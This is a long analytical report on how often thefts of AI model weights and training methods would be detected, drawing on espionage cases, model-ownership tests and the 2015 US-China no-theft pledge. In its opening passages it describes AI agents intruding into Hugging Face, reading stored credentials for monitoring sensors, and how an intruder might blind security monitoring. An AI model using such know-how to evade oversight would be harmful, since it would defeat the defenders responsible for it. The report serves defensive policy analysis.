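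AI developers' disadvantages mostly concern who has access. Researchers need to read the methods they work on, so an insider like Ding already has access that an outside hacker would have to gain. Valuable material is also held outside the developer's own network, as the Mercor breach showed. Models run on partners' machines too, and the distillers reached Claude partly through third-party cloud platforms. If an intruder copied weights from a partner's data centre, the developer might depend on the partner to notice, though a careful partner could also notice something the developer had missed.

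An intruder may also be able to interfere with security monitoring. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's monitoring tool. A thief with such access might learn what the defenders can see, or try to stop them from seeing it.

AI helps defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that it says would usually take days. It had first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence looked like an attack. It then used an open model from Z.AI, one of the six Chinese firms that the American advisory later accused. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models.

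For an attacker, the main gain from using agents is speed. Companies in Mandiant's caseload that found an intruder themselves took a median of nine days to do so, while the agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. An agent sent to steal a single document could be gone before most of those companies noticed. The attack on Hugging Face was very noisy, which helped expose it, but an operator who wanted secrecy could make an agent work slowly. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking skills soon. Attackers now at RAND's third level might then be able to do what only states could do before.

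The companies' plans suggest where they think they are weak. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, more monitoring of its agents' reasoning and tighter control over access to weights. Hugging Face, where an intruder spread through the systems over a weekend, now wants every serious alert to reach someone within minutes on any day. These changes are sensible, but neither company has shown how often its improved system would catch a spy.

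Developers are probably better than the average company at noticing someone copying their weights, especially if they follow through on these plans. They are probably no better at noticing the theft of a training method that fits in a chat message, and they may well be worse at noticing a state's best hackers or a patient employee. Mandiant's adjusted figure, that victims found about three in five of the intruders who did not announce themselves, would be a generous assumption for such thefts, even before counting those that nobody discovers.

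## Thefts found by outsiders: customers, security firms and intelligence services

A developer that misses a theft may still learn of it from an outsider, as 34 per cent of the victims in Mandiant's 2025 caseload did. If outsiders often catch what victims miss, a government could detect more violations of a no-theft pledge than victims find on their own. Four recent espionage campaigns, one by Russia and three that investigators link to China, show some of the ways outsiders make these discoveries.

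| Campaign | Began | Came to light | Who noticed first | The clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | September 2019 | Late November 2020 | FireEye, a security firm that was also a victim | A second phone on an employee's account |
| Microsoft's cloud email | By 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023 | The US State Department, a customer | Unusual access to mailboxes |
| BRICKSTORM | On average 393 days before detection | In investigations since March 2025 | Unclear | Malware on network devices or in old backups |
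| Salt Typhoon | Possibly late 2022 | By summer 2024 | A US agency or Microsoft; accounts differ | Unusual activity, some of it on federal networks |

### SolarWinds: an alert about a second phone

SolarWinds sells software that organisations use to manage their networks. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), a summary by the US Congress's auditors, attributes the hacking campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. After a trial run with harmless code, the hackers hid a backdoor (a concealed way in) in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software. Nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update.

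The hackers went on to steal from only a small fraction of them. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Kevin Mandia, who ran the security firm FireEye, said Microsoft had counted about 60 organisations that were robbed and the government about 100. FireEye was one of them.

*Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia* (Mandia, 2021) describes how FireEye discovered its intrusion. An alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common whenever a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked and learned that someone else was using the account and had registered the phone.

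Discovering how the intruder had got in took far more work. FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. When they had exhausted every other lead, the earliest trace of the intruder was on a server running SolarWinds software. The update on it contained 18,000 files, and the investigators worked through more than a million lines of low-level code before they found the backdoor. Mandia told the senators that this was the last place anyone would look. FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December 2020 and the next day published what other organisations needed to search for the backdoor.

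In a survey like Mandiant's, FireEye's case would count as internal detection and most of the others as external notification. According to Mandia, the other victims did not know they had been breached until law enforcement or a business partner told them. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the American government's multibillion-dollar security effort had missed the campaign too. He wondered whether everyone would still be unaware of it if FireEye had not detected the intrusion and chosen to disclose it, which no law required.

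With thousands of copies of the backdoor in circulation, someone else might have found it eventually. SecurityWeek reports that another security firm, Volexity, investigated a break-in at a think tank in mid-2020 and concluded that the SolarWinds server was the likely source. But Volexity did not fully understand how the intruders had used the server, and the campaign continued for months. The backdoor was discovered in 2020 in large part because the hackers stole from a company that investigates hacking; an ordinary company might have removed the strange phone without investigating further.

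Attribution took longer than discovery. More than two months after the backdoor became public, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the senators that substantial evidence pointed to the Russian service and none pointed elsewhere. At the same hearing, the head of CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds had hired to investigate, said his company could not corroborate a Russian origin, though it had no reason to doubt it.

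### Microsoft: a customer's home-made alarm

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, reconstructs how the group did it.

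When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key so that its other systems will accept it. Storm-0558 had a copy of one of these keys and could sign its own tokens. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let these tokens open almost any mailbox on the service. The first known access was on 15 May 2023, but Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days, so the group may have started earlier.

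The State Department's security staff noticed odd activity a month later. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which looked for unusual patterns in how applications opened mailboxes. Although the rule had produced false alarms before and this activity could have been mistaken for normal, the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. The State Department lost tens of thousands of emails, either before that date or soon after.

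The rule worked only because the department paid for a premium licence that included a detailed log of mailbox access. Few if any of the other victims had bought that licence, and few organisations that had the log examined it closely. CISA later repeated the theft in a test and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

After lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for the enhanced logging, the company agreed in July 2023 to provide it free, according to CIO Dive. Another customer would now be more likely to have the records, but would still need people who know what to look for. The 2023 discovery depended on one unusually careful customer, and the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for relying on that customer.

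Microsoft took another ten days to realise that the group was using a stolen key. That discovery made the other victims much easier to trace, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so any pass signed with it came from the group. Nobody else could have identified most of those victims.

AI developers can learn more from the theft of the key than from the theft of the emails, because a key is a file, like a model's weights. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations and nine months later still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation, then admitted to the board that it had found no evidence for a central part of it.

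Microsoft suspects a link to an earlier intrusion by the same group, which was in its corporate network between April and August 2021. If the group took the key then, the theft went unnoticed for almost two years. It came to light only because the thief had to use the key on Microsoft's service, where a customer was watching. A thief who copies a model can run it on other machines without returning to the developer's systems.

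### BRICKSTORM: the logs run out first

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese hackers have used against American law firms, software providers and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the hackers had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. The hackers put the backdoor on equipment that cannot run standard detection software and that security teams often do not monitor, such as firewalls and the servers that manage virtual machines.

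If a company keeps logs for the usual 90 days, an investigator who arrives on day 393 of an intrusion has logs for less than a quarter of it. Investigators often could not tell how the hackers had got in.

Several of these thefts resemble what a state would do to obtain an AI developer's algorithmic secrets. The hackers logged in to companies' internal code stores with valid passwords and downloaded whole repositories as compressed files. In some cases they also read the email of developers and system administrators. Neither requires malware on the machine that holds the secrets.

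Yoder and colleagues do not identify who first noticed each intrusion, so we cannot tell how often outsiders discovered the intrusions in this campaign. Outsiders also help by giving victims tools to search for intrusions themselves. Mandiant has published search rules that recognise the BRICKSTORM malware, along with a free scanning program, and several of its customers have found the malware by running such rules over their backups. In several cases, the hackers had already removed the backdoor from the affected machines, and investigators found it only in old backups.

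Mandiant's chief technology officer, Charles Carmakal, told reporters that many organisations would discover current or past intrusions once they used the tools, CyberScoop reports. A survey might well record these as internal detections because the companies would have found the evidence themselves, but they would not have known what to look for without the security firm. The share of intrusions recorded as found by victims therefore includes some that they found with outside help.

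Published search rules have limits against a careful opponent. Mandiant never saw the group use the same malware sample or control address against two victims, so what one victim learns is only partly useful to the next. In one case, the hackers responded to an investigation by planting a new copy of the backdoor set to stay silent for months, so a victim that searched only for suspicious traffic would have found nothing during that time.

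Luck mattered less here than in the email theft, because investigators had many chances to find a sample in a campaign against so many companies. But the outcome for any one victim could depend on whether a backup from the right month still existed.

### Salt Typhoon: two claims to the discovery

Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and intercepted calls and messages of officials and politicians. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the campaign had been under way for up to two years. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, said her agency had spotted the group on federal networks before anyone discovered it at the companies.

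GeekWire, summarising a New York Times report, credits Microsoft researchers who noticed unusual activity in 2024. Without them, the telecoms companies might still not have known. Both accounts could be true if CISA and Microsoft each saw a different part of the campaign. No telecoms company was the first to notice in either account.

T-Mobile may be an exception. The company said it had detected suspicious behaviour on its routers and removed the intruders before they reached any customer data (Fortune, 2024). T-Mobile disclosed this after the press had begun reporting the campaign, so it may have known what to look for. Public accounts contain little detail about what led to any of these discoveries, which makes Salt Typhoon weaker evidence than SolarWinds or the email theft. It is still evidence against the idea that governments learn of thefts only from victims.

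### How one careful victim exposes the rest

Only one of the 22 organisations affected by the email theft, or less than 5 per cent, discovered it. FireEye, which discovered the SolarWinds campaign, was one of about 100 organisations robbed. A single discovery led investigators to dozens of other victims. If the American government had learned only of the intrusions that victims noticed unaided, it would have known about a tiny fraction of either campaign.

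Some victims learned of the theft after the government did. On 10 July 2023, Microsoft gave the FBI a list of the U.S. email accounts that Storm-0558 had entered. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that when agents contacted the owners, some did not know that anyone had read their email, although Microsoft said it had sent warnings by text message, email and pop-up.

These cases are a serious objection to treating the victims' own detection rate as a ceiling on how many thefts are discovered. They show that a typical victim's detection rate may matter less than the skill of the best-defended one, because a government checking a pledge needs only one proven theft to show a violation.

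A thief can reduce this risk by robbing fewer victims. A state that wants AI technology has only a handful of leading developers to target and could prepare a separate method for each. If it robs one developer with a method it has never used elsewhere, there is no better-defended victim to raise the alarm. It would risk being exposed by another victim, as happened with SolarWinds, mainly if it broke in through something the developers share with many other companies, such as a cloud provider or a widely used program.

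Like the known thefts from AI developers, the four campaigns give no rate, because a campaign that nobody found could not be among them.

### Watching the thief

Evidence of a theft may also turn up on servers the thief rented. After the State Department raised the alarm in June 2023, American authorities used a legal order to obtain a copy of the disk of a server that Storm-0558 had rented from a US company. Analysis of a seized server revealed another compromised account at the department that its own staff had not found. Easterly said that CISA's sighting of Salt Typhoon similarly allowed law enforcement to seek legal orders for servers the hackers had rented.

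In both cases, investigators needed an earlier detection to know which server to ask for. A seizure can show that a theft was larger than the victim thought, but it will rarely reveal a theft that nobody suspects. Investigators also can't seize servers beyond their legal reach. Storm-0558 had previously used better-hidden networks, and Microsoft believes an earlier disruption forced the group onto simpler ones. The BRICKSTORM hackers hid behind commercial privacy services and a network of hijacked home and office routers.

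An intelligence service inside the thief's network can detect a theft even if the victim notices nothing. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur reported that the Dutch service AIVD had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in the summer of 2014. The service had also gained access to a security camera and could see who came and went. Later in 2014, the Dutch watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans.

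The account came from anonymous officials, but if it is right, an allied government learned of an intrusion by watching the intruder, and could have done so even if the State Department had kept no logs. Spying on the thief is therefore the most valuable addition to the victims' own detection, especially for algorithmic secrets, whose theft may leave no trace at the developer. An intelligence service with access to a foreign laboratory might see a rival's design document arrive there.

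Such access is hard to get and keep. The Dutch were no longer in Cozy Bear's network when the story appeared. The American government regards the group as part of the Russian service it blames for the SolarWinds campaign, which no government is known to have noticed before FireEye did. An intelligence service that once watched a group closely can therefore miss a major operation by it a few years later.

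A government that learns of a theft this way may be unable to prove it in public. If the Dutch had published pictures from the camera, the Russians would have known which camera to disconnect, and the Dutch would have lost their warning of the next attack. The Dutch would also have had to admit to hacking another country's network, which would be awkward while accusing that country of hacking. In a dispute over a no-theft pledge, the accused state could deny everything and ask for the evidence.

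Officials can get around this by telling the victim where to look without explaining how they know. If the victim then finds the intruder in its own records, it has evidence it can show others. If the logs have already expired, the government knows about the theft but cannot prove it. Keeping logs longer would therefore make intelligence more useful for enforcing a pledge, even if the developer got no better at noticing intruders.

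### Recognising a stolen model in use

A developer might also discover that its weights were stolen by recognising its own model in someone else's hands. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests training the model to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase. If a suspicious new model appears online, the developer can enter the passphrase and check for that response, which requires no more access than any customer has.

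A thief who has a model's weights can fine-tune them, or train them further on new data, which can gradually weaken a mark that the owner put into the model. In *Membership is Ownership*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a test that relies on what the model retains from its training data. They developed it for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

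1. The owner keeps part of the training data secret. In one of the experiments, this was 5,000 of 50,000 images.
2. An examiner adds noise to each secret image and uses the suspect model to restore it. A model tends to restore images it trained on more accurately than images it has never seen.
3. The examiner counts a hit whenever the error is below a threshold. The threshold for each image is set so that an unrelated model would rarely fall below it.
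4. The examiner compares the number of hits with what chance would produce, and compares the suspect with public models that have no connection to the owner's.

Suppose the threshold is set so that an unrelated model would score hits on 1 per cent of images, or about 50 in 5,000. If the suspect model scored 100, the probability of at least that many hits by chance would be less than one in a billion, provided that the threshold is accurate and the hits are independent. Thousands of images together can provide strong evidence, although a single hit proves little because some images are easy for any model to restore.

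Jiang and colleagues require odds of less than one in a million on both comparisons before they declare a match. They report that the test stayed stable when they fine-tuned the copied models or disturbed their weights. The test leaves the owner's model unchanged, so it does not reduce that model's quality. These results are encouraging for image generators, but a large language model may see much of its training text only once, which could leave a fainter trace, so the approach would need separate testing there.

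The examiner needs full access to both models, so the developer would have to trust the examiner with its weights and secret images. Jiang and colleagues have in mind a court that could order a company to hand over a suspect model, but no court can order a foreign intelligence service to hand over a model it denies having. A pledge could provide for inspections, but the inspectors would have to know which computers to examine, and the inspected state would worry that they might copy its own models.

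A clear match would show that one model derives from another, but not who stole the weights. A private hacker might have taken them and sold them to the company that now runs the model. If the test also flagged distilled models, it could not distinguish theft of weights from copying through queries. And if a thief took only a training method and used it to build a new model, that model would contain none of the victim's weights. Jiang and colleagues expressly exclude models retrained from scratch.

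The greatest difficulty is that a state has little reason to put a stolen model where anyone can test it. Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia could not compete on price with the original developer, which has more chips and lower costs. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and damage relations with the victim's government. The more plausible uses are private, such as surveillance, weapons development, or speeding up the state's own AI research with a model the developer has not yet released.

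Ownership tests are unlikely to expose a state that runs a stolen model only inside a government laboratory, because no outsider can enter a passphrase into it. The tests would mostly catch thieves who share the model to make money or a political point. They might also catch a state that sold its copy to other governments, because each buyer could also leak it.

### Where the ceiling still holds

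A government can learn of more thefts than victims find for themselves, because outsiders may find others. Outsiders add to the total only when they find thefts that victims would have missed.

Many outsiders rely on much the same evidence as the victim. A security firm that investigates a break-in reads the victim's logs, and if those have expired, the firm knows no more than its client. Detection products from different companies have the same gap if none of them runs on a firewall. The State Department avoided this problem because it had a log that most other victims lacked, and FireEye because it had staff who could reverse-engineer a program. But both relied on traces the intruder had left on systems they used, and would have missed a thief who left no such traces.

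Intelligence about the thief and tests of a suspected copy do not depend on the victim's records. They are the best grounds for rejecting the ceiling, but a state can do much to block them by changing its networks, telling only a few people about the theft, and running the stolen model on isolated machines. A state that has signed a no-theft pledge and intends to break it has more reason than most to do this.

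Outsiders therefore have a fair chance of exposing a state that breaks into several developers' systems through a shared supplier, and their help could raise the detection rate well above what the average developer achieves alone. They have a much smaller chance if the state copies one developer's weights by a new method and runs the model in secret.

If an employee memorises a training method and explains it to a foreign laboratory, outsiders, like the employer, have almost nothing to find. A government is no more likely than the employer to learn of the theft unless it has a source at that laboratory.

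## The 2015 US-China pledge: judging compliance by counting known intrusions

The United States and China have already made one no-theft pledge. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit, that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking or knowingly support anyone who did. Security firms and officials then argued for years about whether China was complying, judging mostly by how many Chinese intrusions they had found.

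### What the presidents promised

According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the pledge applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". To prove a violation, a government would have to show that hackers took the secrets, that the other government did it or knowingly helped, and that the purpose was commercial. The pledge still allowed hacking for military or political purposes. It also covered only "cyber-enabled" theft, so recruiting an employee who had memorised a training method would not have broken it.

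Xi described the promise more broadly. He left out the commercial limit at the press conference, according to the Obama administration's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes a speech three days earlier in which he said his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form". It also mentions a worry that the agreement might not reflect the intentions of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

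The fact sheet contains no procedure for checking compliance. It sets up twice-yearly meetings where ministers review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and a hotline for problems arising from those requests. A government could use the meetings and hotline to complain about a theft only after discovering it by other means.

Obama told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that his government would be watching. He also said Xi had told him that the Chinese government could not guarantee the behaviour of everyone on Chinese soil, and Obama accepted this. The caveat is reasonable, but it gives a government that breaks the pledge an easy defence, because it can describe any hacker who gets caught as a private criminal.

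### The first accusation, after three weeks

On 19 October 2015 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its American customers since the announcement. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reports that five were technology companies and two were pharmaceutical companies, and that CrowdStrike's software blocked every attempt. The firm linked the hackers to the Chinese government partly through the servers and tools they used. It concluded that the choice of targets suited the theft of trade secrets better than traditional spying. The first attempt came on 26 September, the day after the announcement, and CrowdStrike warned that its list was not exhaustive, in a passage quoted in *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking* (Carr, 2015).

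A rival firm, FireEye, told Menn that it was too early to call this economic espionage. A blog post, emptywheel's *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof* (2015), objects that CrowdStrike's timeline showed 11 attempts, none of which obtained data, so nobody could tell what the hackers wanted or who would have received the data. It adds that governments also have security reasons to break into technology companies, as the United States did with the Chinese firm Huawei. Proof of a commercial purpose might come only years later, when a Chinese company started selling a copy of the product.

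The attempts did not establish the hackers' purpose, as the objection says, but they did suggest that Chinese state hackers were still targeting private companies. Anyone enforcing a pledge like this one also faces a trade-off, because the earlier a company stops an intruder, the less it learns about what the intruder came to steal.

China's Foreign Ministry replied that the government opposed all hacking and theft of commercial secrets, and that such attacks were secretive and crossed borders. At the press conference, Xi had asked the United States to raise any concerns through existing channels and not to politicise the issue.

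### FireEye's count of 262 intrusions

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) used far more data. The company, which by then owned Mandiant, combined Mandiant's investigations with its own customer monitoring and data from its security products. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 cases in which hackers had got into a victim's network, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. It attributed the intrusions to 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests.

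FireEye documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cites a 90 per cent fall over two years and reports that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping the pledge.

FireEye itself was more cautious, describing the agreement as one of many changes and finding that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

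The report lists ten examples of these later intrusions, and FireEye did not record business files leaving the network in any of them. In two, the intruders had collected files, apparently to send them out. One set concerned navigation software and the other technology used in American military projects. FireEye acknowledges that material like navigation technology can have both military and commercial uses, so investigators often cannot tell which kind of spying they have found unless they know how the thief used the data.

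### What the American government concluded

The most important official finding came from an American investigation of China's trade practices. In a memorandum of 22 March 2018 (Federal Register, 2018), the president stated that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into and theft from American companies' networks. He used this and other findings to justify new tariffs.

The memorandum says that the thefts supported China's scientific progress, military modernisation and economic development. The pledge prohibited only theft meant to help companies compete, so the memorandum does not quite say that China broke it. Its finding also gives no cases or dates, so it does not separate thefts after September 2015 from earlier ones. According to Inside Cybersecurity, the State Department repeated the conclusion but said only that the United States was "closely monitoring" whether China kept its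 commitments.

A few weeks later, *Careful what you wish for* (2018), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement. It attributed this partly to the pledge's wording, which prohibits only "knowingly" supporting theft and so may have encouraged Chinese hackers to work in ways their government could plausibly deny. The two assessments are compatible, since China could have kept stealing from companies without leaving proof of a violation.

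Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, reports that the United States later accused China of breaking the pledge, and notes that neither president had said where commercial spying ended and security spying began. Chinese leaders may have regarded the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses as permitted, and the Trump administration blurred the line further by treating economic security as part of national security. An advanced AI model has both kinds of use, so a new pledge with the 2015 wording would leave a state free to steal one for military use.

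### What a monthly count measures

Everyone who cited the fall in intrusions was relying on a count of known cases, which depends on two quantities:

known intrusions = actual intrusions × detected share.

When a single firm counts intrusions, the detected share is the fraction of them that the firm discovers or hears about. That share depends on both who the firm's customers are and how well the hackers hide.

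Suppose the count of known intrusions falls from 60 a month to 5, and the firm originally detected half of all intrusions, so there were 120 a month. Each row of this table describes a scenario that would produce the same fall.

| What changed | Actual intrusions afterwards | Detected share afterwards | Known intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of intrusions | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Both | 40 | 12.5% | 5 |
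| Only detection | 120 | 4.2% | 5 |
| Detection fell and intrusions rose | 200 | 2.5% | 5 |

The count alone cannot show which row is true. A report by a State Department advisory body similarly suggested that FireEye's figures might simply reflect the firm seeing less of what Chinese hackers did, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks ‘Ongoing’*.

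For changes in detection to explain the whole fall, the detected share would have to shrink to a twelfth of its former size in two years. The hackers would not have needed to become twelve times better at hiding, because FireEye also had less time to discover the most recent intrusions. It published its report in June 2016, two years after the intrusions of April 2014 but only a few weeks after those of May 2016.

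Mandiant's median dwell time for 2015 gives a rough idea of how much the delay in detection matters. Suppose half of the intruders who are ever discovered are found within 146 days, with the same chance of discovery every day. Then about 13 per cent of those present in May 2016 would have been found by the time FireEye published a month later. FireEye knew of fewer than five intrusions for May 2016 when it published, but it would have known of only about ten, rather than more than 70, even if the hackers had been as active as in April 2014.

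This probably exaggerates the effect, because FireEye monitored some customers continuously and would have caught some intruders sooner. But the numbers for the last few months before publication are clearly unreliable. On the same assumptions, the count for June 2015 would already have been about 82 per cent complete. The evidence for a fall before the pledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a fall after it, and the pledge could not have caused the earlier fall.

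FireEye's chart shows *active* intrusions, so one that lasted a year presumably appears in twelve monthly totals. If companies had started removing intruders sooner, the monthly count would have fallen even if break-ins had continued at the same rate.

### Why the count may have fallen

One explanation for the decline is that China kept its promise. Laura Galante, who ran FireEye's threat intelligence, gave this some support in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016), where she said that the firm still saw break-ins but no longer saw data theft "at such a volume as before". The main evidence against this explanation is that the decline began before the pledge. FireEye also found a decline at public-sector organisations, which the pledge did not protect.

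American pressure fits the timing better. In February 2013 Mandiant publicly traced years of theft from companies to a PLA unit, and in May 2014 the United States charged five PLA officers with hacking American firms. FireEye's count was still above 70 the month before the charges and began to fall soon afterwards. In 2015 the United States was also preparing sanctions. *US-China agreement on hackers marks progress on cybertheft issue* (Wiseman and Dilanian, 2015) reports that CrowdStrike's co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, credited the threat of sanctions with bringing China to negotiate. If this is right, the restraint was real but came from fear of punishment, and the pledge was as much a result of that fear as a cause of the restraint.

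China was also reorganising its forces. Xi's campaign against corruption targeted officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends, which could include hacking companies for private clients. At the end of 2015, he moved the military's hacking operations into a new Strategic Support Force. Units that are moving or losing staff may hack less for a while. If this explains the drop, the count of known intrusions should have recovered later.

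The number of known intrusions did rise again, at least in some data. China was the most active state in the intrusions CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2018. CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that Chinese-linked hackers targeted technology companies more than any other industry. One group's password-guessing campaign affected more than 340 American organisations. But the rise does not prove that the reorganisation caused the earlier fall. Burke suggests that Xi may have considered the pledge a personal promise to Obama, which expired when Donald Trump took office.

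The last explanation is that Chinese hackers got better at avoiding detection. Recorded Future (2023), a threat intelligence firm, describes a new wave of Chinese state hacking in the late 2010s, after a period of transition that followed the agreement, that put much more effort into evading detection and attribution. This would mean that a smaller share of intrusions is detected today than in 2014.

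It is less convincing as an explanation of the fall between 2014 and 2016. FireEye looked for a coordinated change in how the groups worked and found none. One group had used the same tools and infrastructure against chemical companies since mid-2014. Another adopted tools that were harder to detect, but probably because a report had exposed its old ones. However, FireEye could examine only the groups it could still detect, so a group that had become undetectable would have looked as if it had stopped operating.

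The most plausible account combines these explanations. American pressure and the reorganisation probably reduced the careless, large-scale theft of the early 2010s, and the hackers who continued or returned later were harder to catch. The pledge may have reduced theft further, but nobody can tell by how much from the number of intrusions that firms discovered.

### Evidence that could separate restraint from concealment

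Some kinds of evidence would look different depending on whether hackers had stopped or had only become harder to find.

| Evidence | If there were fewer intrusions | If the hackers hid better |
|---|---|---|
| Later searches of old logs and backups | Few new cases from the quiet period | Many new cases |
| Time intruders had been inside when discovered | Little change | Longer |
| Staged attacks using the hackers' newest methods | Defenders notice as many as before | Defenders notice fewer |
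| Sources inside the hacking units | Fewer orders to rob companies | As many orders as before |

The first would take the least work. FireEye could have repeated its count for 2015 and 2016 several years later, using what investigators had since learned about Chinese tools. A large upward revision would have pointed to concealment, but a small one would have been only weak evidence of restraint, because many companies would have deleted the relevant logs by then.

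Comparing Chinese intrusions with those by other groups would also help, because a firm that had lost sight of hackers in general should have counted fewer Russian and criminal intrusions as well. FireEye did not publish such counts in its report, but it wrote that other state-backed groups were expanding their operations and that Chinese activity had become less dominant. This makes a general loss of visibility less likely, though Chinese groups in particular may have become better at hiding.

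An analyst could isolate the pledge's effect by comparing Chinese intrusions into companies with those into government agencies, which the pledge still allowed. If the pledge had worked, intrusions into companies should have fallen more. Better hiding or a general reorganisation would probably have reduced both counts. FireEye's monthly chart combines all victims, so it can't be used for this comparison.

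Counting known intrusions would be even less useful for judging a pledge not to steal from AI developers, because there are so few developers. Suppose governments learned of an average of two state thefts of AI technology a year, at random times. Even if a pledge changed nothing, there would be a 14 per cent chance of a year with no known thefts, which the signatories might mistake for compliance.

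### The AI talks of 2026

The US-China AI talks have not yet produced an announced commitment on theft. In September 2026, the White House said the new dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and China's State Council used nearly the same words, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement, as quoted there, mentions theft. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

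Theft was a current concern because the American advisory on distillation had come out only recently. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote a consultant, George Chen, who expected more sensitive subjects such as distillation might come up at later meetings, once the two sides had built some trust.

The November agenda was also about safety. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

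In September, Bessent described the planned channel for AI incidents as a way to report any that could threaten national security, which might have included the theft of a powerful model's weights. In November he described it more narrowly, as a way for each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving *its own* models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident would have to be to warrant a warning, or what would happen after one.

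A channel like that would suit accidents such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, because a government could report the accident before the other side mistook it for state theft. But a government that had stolen a model would be unlikely to report it. The victim's government would need to file a complaint with enough evidence to require an answer. The 2015 arrangements came closer to providing for such complaints, with a procedure for requests about hacking and a hotline for disputes over those requests.

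## From detection rates to the chance of catching a violation

The 2015 pledge left open how likely either government was to catch the other breaking it, and what likelihood would have been good enough. Arms controllers have debated the second question for decades, and some have given numerical answers.

### What arms controllers ask for

The American standard for effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, who led the US delegation at the start of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, an American-Soviet ban on a whole class of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* quotes the definition he gave the Senate. Verification is effective if the United States would detect the other side breaking the limits "in any militarily significant way", and would do so "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side the benefit.

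Hafemeister recounts in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that Secretary of State James Baker, during the 1992 hearings on the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also wanted to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk. This requirement suits the theft of algorithmic secrets, because fifty stolen documents may matter a great deal even if one matters little.

Neither definition includes a probability. American intelligence agencies do use probabilities, according to the Arms Control Association. So does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

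| Level | American intelligence agencies | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% |
| Low | 10% | 20% |

The IAEA's figures come from the 2022 edition of its glossary; the 2001 edition gave only the high and low levels. The figures are targets for planning an inspection. Inspectors measure enough items to have, say, a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that the state has tampered with. The IAEA warns that the chance it achieves may be lower, because a measurement can fail to show that an item is defective. An AI developer has the same problem when it notices an intruder but cannot tell whether the intruder copied anything.

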